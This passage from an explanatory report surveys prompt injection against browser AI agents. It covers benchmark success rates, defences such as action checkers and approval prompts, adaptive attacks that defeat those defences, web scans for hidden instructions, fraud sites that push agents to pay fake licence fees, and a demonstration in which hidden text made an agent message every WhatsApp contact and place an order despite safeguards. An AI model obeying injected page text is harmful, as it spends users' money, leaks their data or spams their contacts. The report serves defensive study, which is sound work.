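The tests behind these rows measure different things, so the rows don't show that Claude got worse. The 1.4% is the share of all attacks that succeeded, while the 57.1% is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time.

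A model that resists most single attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, probably because the model resists every attempt in some scenarios.

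Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. Anthropic's system card reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over its predecessor were in resistance to injections, including in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the card's finding that no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the card's broader comparison, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

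This kind of training should help against hidden English sentences such as AdvAgent's, because the model learns to recognise and refuse instructions from a page. It may help less against WebMirage, whose altered photograph contains no instruction to refuse. Poor transfer from open models is probably what protects Claude and GPT models from computed pixel changes.

### Warnings and worked examples in the prompt

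A warning in the prompt is easy to add but gives little protection. Cao and colleagues report that one lowered the success rate of visible injections from 77.0% to 75.0% for a browser agent with an older Gemini model. Zhang and colleagues tried warnings from three earlier studies, and their agents completed the harmful act at least as often with a warning as without one. The warnings tell the model to ignore injections or pop-ups, but the agent may treat a notice that the user's session has expired as an ordinary obstacle to get past.

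Worked examples did better in one case. In-Context Defense adds to the prompt a few short examples of an agent reasoning about a suspicious page before choosing an action. With four such examples, Zhang and colleagues' screenshot-only agent completed the harmful act in 36.9% of runs, down from 92.0%. For the agent that also received a list of elements, the rate stayed at about 90%. The examples apparently taught the first agent to close pop-ups resembling those in the prompt, so they would probably help less against an attack without a pop-up.

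### Checking each action against the user's request

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, developed DeAction, which checks what the agent is about to do:

1. A language model decides quickly whether the action is an obvious step in the user's task. If it is, the agent goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the model looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts the result and decides whether it serves the user's request.
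3. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction tells the agent why, and the agent proposes another one. It can do so up to three times.

DeAction also keeps a short written summary of the steps so far, because an action may make sense only in light of them.

| Agent | ASR without DeAction | ASR with DeAction | Normal tasks completed without DeAction | Normal tasks completed with DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
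| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

A warning prompt lowered the attack success rate for OpenCUA-72B only to 24%. DeAction also helped agents resume the user's task after an attack. With DeAction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76% of the user's tasks in the attacked environments, up from 44%. All the attack success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 tasks per agent, so the 2% rate may represent a single successful attack.

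DeAction's main drawback is that it slows the agent. The check took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step, although the quick first stage was enough for 45% of actions. On recorded actions that people had labelled, the best version missed about 23% of those that departed from the user's task, and about one in ten of its alarms was wrong. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could mislead it, and that it sometimes misidentified the element the agent was about to click.

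Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested DeAction against their fixed pop-ups. It lowered the rate of completed attacks from 92.0% to 60.9% for the screenshot-only agent and from 89.3% to 70.4% for the agent with a list of elements. They ran DeAction with a small open model instead of GPT-5.1, which probably made it less accurate. They also ended each run at the first blocked action, so DeAction couldn't help the agent find a better one. Signing in again also looks much more like part of a normal task than most injected goals do.

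In the same study, DeAction raised a false alarm in only 5 of 60 harmless runs with screenshots alone, but in 43 of 60 with a list of elements. Most people would switch off a defence that interrupted them that often.

Checking an agent's actions can work against hidden triggers without detecting the trigger itself. If WebInject makes an agent click on a blank part of the page or declare an unfinished task complete, the action may look wrong even though the page looks normal. But many attacks produce actions that fit the user's request. For example, an agent attacked with EIA types the right address into the wrong field, and one attacked with WebMirage buys a fern when the user has asked for one.

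DeAction also reads the attacked screenshot, so a trigger might influence the check as well as the agent. Google tries to avoid this in Chrome, where a separate model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each action without seeing untrusted page content. According to 9to5Google, it receives only metadata about the action. If it rejects the action, the agent must make a new plan, and after repeated failures the agent hands control back to the user.

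Because the critic is isolated, it has to judge an action from a short description such as "click on product 7", which may not reveal that product 7 is the wrong one. It should be good at stopping an agent that opens the user's email during a shopping task, but it is unlikely to notice a biased choice between two ferns.

### Asking the user

All three vendors require the user's approval for some actions. OpenAI's agent is designed to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Chrome's agent needs approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites, according to AiNews. Anthropic's Chrome extension originally had Claude ask by default before publishing, buying or sharing personal data (Willison, 2025). Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate in the mode without approvals "still a catastrophic failure rate".

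Approval works regardless of how the attacker influenced the model, as long as the user notices the problem. A request to send a resignation letter would surprise almost anyone who had asked for an out-of-office reply. The user would be much less likely to notice that the agent had chosen a fern from a dishonest seller, particularly if the price was reasonable. With EIA, the user might approve sharing an address that the order requires, with no sign that it will go to someone else.

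Frequent approval requests also make an agent less useful, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. OpenAI advises users to check that the action and the information involved are right. For the most sensitive sites, ChatGPT Atlas has a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to keep the user aware and in control.

### Limits on sites and accounts

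Other measures limit the damage if an attack succeeds. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts. A trigger could still make it open the wrong page or report false information, but it couldn't send email from the user's account. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever the task doesn't require a login. The drawback is that a logged-out agent can't look up an order or answer a message.

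Anthropic's extension lets users grant or withdraw access to individual sites. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets go further by restricting the agent to sites relevant to the current task. For the fern order, these might be the plant shop and its payment provider. If a pop-up led to a login page at an unknown address, the browser could refuse to open that page, however harmless the pop-up looked.

The hard part is deciding which sites are relevant. A strict list will block legitimate payment pages, but if the list grows whenever the agent asks for another site, an injected instruction could make the agent ask for the attacker's. A list also does nothing against an attack that stays on the shop's own pages, as WebMirage does.

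### Plans that the page can't change

A stricter design separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps in advance: search for ferns, open the cheapest, add it to the basket, ask the user before paying. A second model reads the pages but can return only the details a step needs, such as a price or the number of a button. Text on a page can't add a step, such as opening the user's email, because the planner never receives that text.

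The page would still supply the details. The second model has to decide which number belongs to the cheapest fern, and an altered photograph could influence that decision. The developer could reduce this risk by having ordinary code compare the prices, but many requests, such as finding a plant that looks good in a dark hallway, depend more on the model's judgement.

Real websites also interrupt plans with cookie notices, expired sessions and out-of-stock items. An agent will fail at many ordinary tasks unless it can depart from its plan when this happens, so it needs some way to tell a real interruption from a false one.

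### Ten rounds against each defence

Zhang and colleagues built the AdaptiveVPI benchmark to test defences against an attacker who knows them. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each of the two agent types, 360 in all. In the fixed test, every defence faced the same pages. In the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the defence and feedback from it, and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up and the look of the attacker's pages, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful act before the defence intervened.

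| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adaptive | With list of elements, fixed | With list of elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not reported | 89.3% | not reported |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Warnings, average of three | 97.5% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
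| Worked examples | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all configurations | 78.2% | 91.87% | 81.4% | 91.99% |

The averages cover 10 defence configurations for the screenshot-only agent and 11 for the agent with a list of elements. They are very poor, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Adapting the attack made a large difference only where a defence had worked at first. SnapGuard lost most of its effect with both types of agent, and DeAction and the worked examples lost much of theirs with the screenshot-only agent.

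Part of the increase is unrelated to evading defences. One of the simple image filters never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, yet the attack's success rate against the agent with a list of elements still rose from 89.3% to 95.6%, apparently because the revised pop-ups were more persuasive.

WARD's results are the most surprising because Cao and colleagues trained it against an adaptive attacker. In their test, an attacker with ten attempts got past the larger version on only 3.1% of the samples. But they discarded any injection that a second model didn't classify as valid and malicious. Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups contain ordinary notices, and the harm comes from where they lead, so WARD's training probably included few attacks like them. Resistance to one adaptive attacker may not carry over to another who can use a different kind of attack.

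The background of each AdaptiveVPI page was a picture of a website, so the pop-up's button was probably one of the few things the agent could use, which may have raised the success rates. The main tests used one open model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers reused the pages against two other open models, average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models or the safeguards in the vendors' browsers.

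The benchmark is only indirect evidence about hidden triggers, because its pop-ups are plainly visible and Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel perturbations. The results don't show how often an adaptive attacker could get a hidden label past a comparison of the tree with the screenshot, or a perturbed photograph past SnapGuard. They do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks can be a poor guide to how well a defence will work once attackers know about it.

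Earlier research on text defences had similar results. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which adaptive attackers got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and another in which they got past all eight defences against indirect prompt injection. Many of those defences had looked strong against fixed attacks.

None of these figures measures a defence that limits which sites an agent may visit. All of the harmful buttons in AdaptiveVPI led to an address the attacker controlled, so a browser that kept the agent on the original site would have stopped these attacks. Rewording the pop-up can mislead a model that judges the page, but the button would still lead to a blocked address.

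## Have hidden triggers been found outside the laboratory?

Researchers have found hidden instructions for AI systems on thousands of real web pages, and criminals have used such instructions in at least two attempted frauds. In demonstrations, hidden text has also controlled agents in commercial browsers. All of these triggers were written in ordinary language. No report describes a trigger computed by gradient search, in text or in pixels, but the large scans had almost no way of finding one.

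### Scans of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first used a program to find well-known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text belonged on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

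Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra information or promote their business. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google considered them crude. Attackers had apparently not even adopted the data theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

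The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages in a million, close to the ten in a million assumed in the earlier example about false alarms. Users probably come across injected pages less often than that, because the rate was lower on the most popular sites.

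Most of these injections were not written to harm an agent's user. The researchers added injections found through two search engines for internet servers, bringing the total to 15,387. About 55% were meant to spoil the output of any program reading the page, for example by making it produce random numbers. About 27% were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 10% promoted a product, person or website. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets. Some injections had more than one purpose.

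Site operators placed 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. 18% were in material that others contributed, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. Many of the site operators seem to have been trying to block programs that copy their content, so their large share doesn't mean that they are the main threat to people who shop with an agent.

### Much of the hidden text would never reach a web agent

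Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of the injections as invisible to people. Most are in places that browsers never display, such as code comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page. These can affect a program that processes the server's raw response, but an agent that reads only the accessibility tree or screenshots wouldn't normally receive them.

The other 30% of the injections were in ordinary page elements, and about a third of those had disappeared by the time the researchers checked. Of the rest, 236 were visible and 2,703 were hidden, mostly by low contrast, overlapping elements or a position outside the visible window. Much of the hidden text would stay in the accessibility tree. The hidden count may be a little high because the researchers included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5. W3C recommends at least 4.5 for normal text, but many people can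 read text slightly below that.

The security company Forcepoint published its own finds in the same week as Google. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten injections from live sites, including one that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal and one that tells it to delete files. Sorting them by hiding place shows how few would reach an agent through the tree:

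| Where the text was | Injections | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the source code | 4 | No |
| Element under `display:none` | 2 | Not normally |
| Metadata tag | 1 | No |
| Visually hidden element marked `aria-hidden` | 1 | Usually not |
| Tiny, nearly transparent text | 1 | Yes |
| Plain view | 1 | Yes |

Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched, so we can't calculate a rate from the ten cases. He takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates covered 95% of their injections, but they don't consider this repetition proof of coordination. People can copy a well-known phrase without working together. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

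The most elaborate page in these reports was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts 24 injection attempts on the page, meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve the scam. The page's author used many hiding methods, including a script that drew some of the text as an image. This is the closest any of the scans came to finding a pixel trigger, but the image still contained readable words. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertisement checker.

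### Do the injections work?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot of the rendered page, the format most like an accessibility tree. Small models did worst, following the injection in 8% of plain-text runs, while closed commercial models followed an injection in only 5 of 800 runs.

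These rates are hard to apply to web agents. An injection in a server header would be missing from the plain text, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded such cases. Some models also failed because the raw page was too long, and each failed run counted as an unsuccessful attack. Above all, the models only had to write a summary, and a model that resists a request for random numbers might still click the wrong button.

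### What a search for phrases can't find

The scans used string matching. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, collected from earlier research and varied with synonyms. This method finds a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions, but it would miss a typical GCG trigger or a note like EIA's, because neither contains such a phrase. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect attacks through images either.

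The results also depend on which phrases the researchers searched for. Of the injections they found, 99% contained instructions for the model to abandon its task, but they had searched mostly for wording of that kind. An injection that only stated a false price would not have appeared in the data.

A perplexity filter might find GCG strings, but Khodayari and colleagues considered full-text perplexity too computationally demanding for more than a billion pages. Wrongly flagging even 0.1% of pages would also leave 1.2 million harmless pages to review, whereas the phrase search produced 31,206 matches from all sources.

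Common Crawl's archive leaves out sites that require a login, including most social media. It can also miss triggers that a malicious site shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. The missing login-only pages matter because an attack on an agent could do some of the most harm in personal accounts and social media feeds.

### Two fraud campaigns

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The operator filled the site's code with search terms so that an agent looking for programming help would be more likely to find it. The operator also used text outside the visible window and metadata meant for search engines to tell the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The agent could pay by card or cryptocurrency,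 and the site then displayed a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an environment without real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them was a leading model by then.

The test shows that the website could deceive some agents, but not that the hidden text was responsible. The visible page also offered the fake licence, because the operator wanted to cheat human programmers too. Zscaler doesn't report a comparison with the hidden text removed. A model might have paid because the page looked like a normal shop for software licences.

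It is also unclear whether the site ever made money from an agent. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media, none matched the small amount the site requested. The wallet wouldn't show card payments, so this doesn't rule out victims. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the site may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

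In the second campaign, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake address as the official one and rank it first. Zscaler again used 26 models, this time asking them which addresses to trust:

- When the models also had the real DeBank site, none accepted the fake.
- When they had other sources but not the official address, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
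- When they had only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

Zscaler summarises this as two failures among 26 models, though only one model failed under any one condition. The result also suggests an easy precaution, giving the agent a trusted address for comparison.

The reports from different companies overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice. The page with the $5,000 PayPal request appears in both the Forcepoint and Unit 42 reports. Zscaler connected the fake documentation site it reported to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website. One of those websites sells running shoes, and Unit 42 had already described it in March as an attempt to make agents buy them.

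### Faint text in Perplexity's browser

Demonstrations on commercial products give better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do, because the researchers attack the whole product, including its safeguards. But the researchers usually report a few successes without saying how many attempts failed.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, tested Comet, Perplexity's browser, in October 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. A Comet user could take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. The researchers hid text on the page by making it too faint for people to notice, but Comet could read it. The assistant treated the text as a command and used its browser tools to carry it out.

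Like WebInject, this attack reached the agent through pixels, but Chaikin and Sahib used a normal instruction that they made hard to see, so they needed no gradients or access to the model. They suspect that Comet used text recognition to extract the words, though they couldn't confirm this because the browser's code isn't public. If they are right, a content filter could check the extracted words before they reached the model.

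The attack is also limited because the user had to take the screenshot. An agent that captures the screen in every round would come across faint text without the user taking a screenshot.

Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published the details on October 21. Its post contains no reply from Perplexity and doesn't say whether the flaw was fixed. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed an earlier flaw, which Brave disclosed in August. On October 22, Perplexity published a post on its defences, in which it called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem.

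Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. It resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones as soon as the user asked it to open the attacker's page.

### A message to every WhatsApp contact

The most serious demonstration came from Zenity, a security company that presented its work on ChatGPT Atlas in August 2026. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. Hidden instructions on the newsletter page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp account, which was already logged in, and send every contact an invitation to sign up for the same newsletter. The attack could then spread to any contacts who gave the task to a vulnerable agent.

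In a second experiment, Atlas added a delivery address to an Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase, but the researchers eventually got the order placed another way.

Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. It described prompt injection as an area of active research. It is unclear from this reply whether the WhatsApp attack still worked after the updates. OpenAI had also announced that it would close Atlas on August 9, but Gulf News doesn't link the closure to Zenity's work.

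The study covered more than 20 security problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the tools they tested. These findings seem slightly at odds with the low attack success rates that vendors have published, but both can be correct because a benchmark measures how often a set of attacks succeeds, while Zenity needed only one attack that worked and could keep revising it.

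### Why are there no reports of computed triggers?

Attackers may have little reason to compute a trigger, because an English sentence is easy to write and may work on several models. Computed triggers take time to produce and usually fail on closed models, like those most large commercial agents use.

There are also few potential victims. Gulf News describes adoption of browsers with built-in agents as modest so far, and only some agents use an open model that an attacker could copy. Computing a trigger could become more worthwhile as more companies build shopping agents on open models.

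The other possibility is that computed triggers exist but nobody has noticed them. A search for phrases would miss GCG strings even if there were thousands on the web, so finding none is hardly evidence either way. Someone investigating a suspicious page by hand might notice a long string of gibberish, but would be much less likely to suspect a product photograph.

For text, the first explanation seems more likely. According to Google, attackers hadn't adopted published data theft prompts that need no gradients, so it would be surprising if many had moved on to a harder method. The case is weaker for pictures because the large scans didn't examine them, and customers misled by something like WebMirage would be unlikely to complain.
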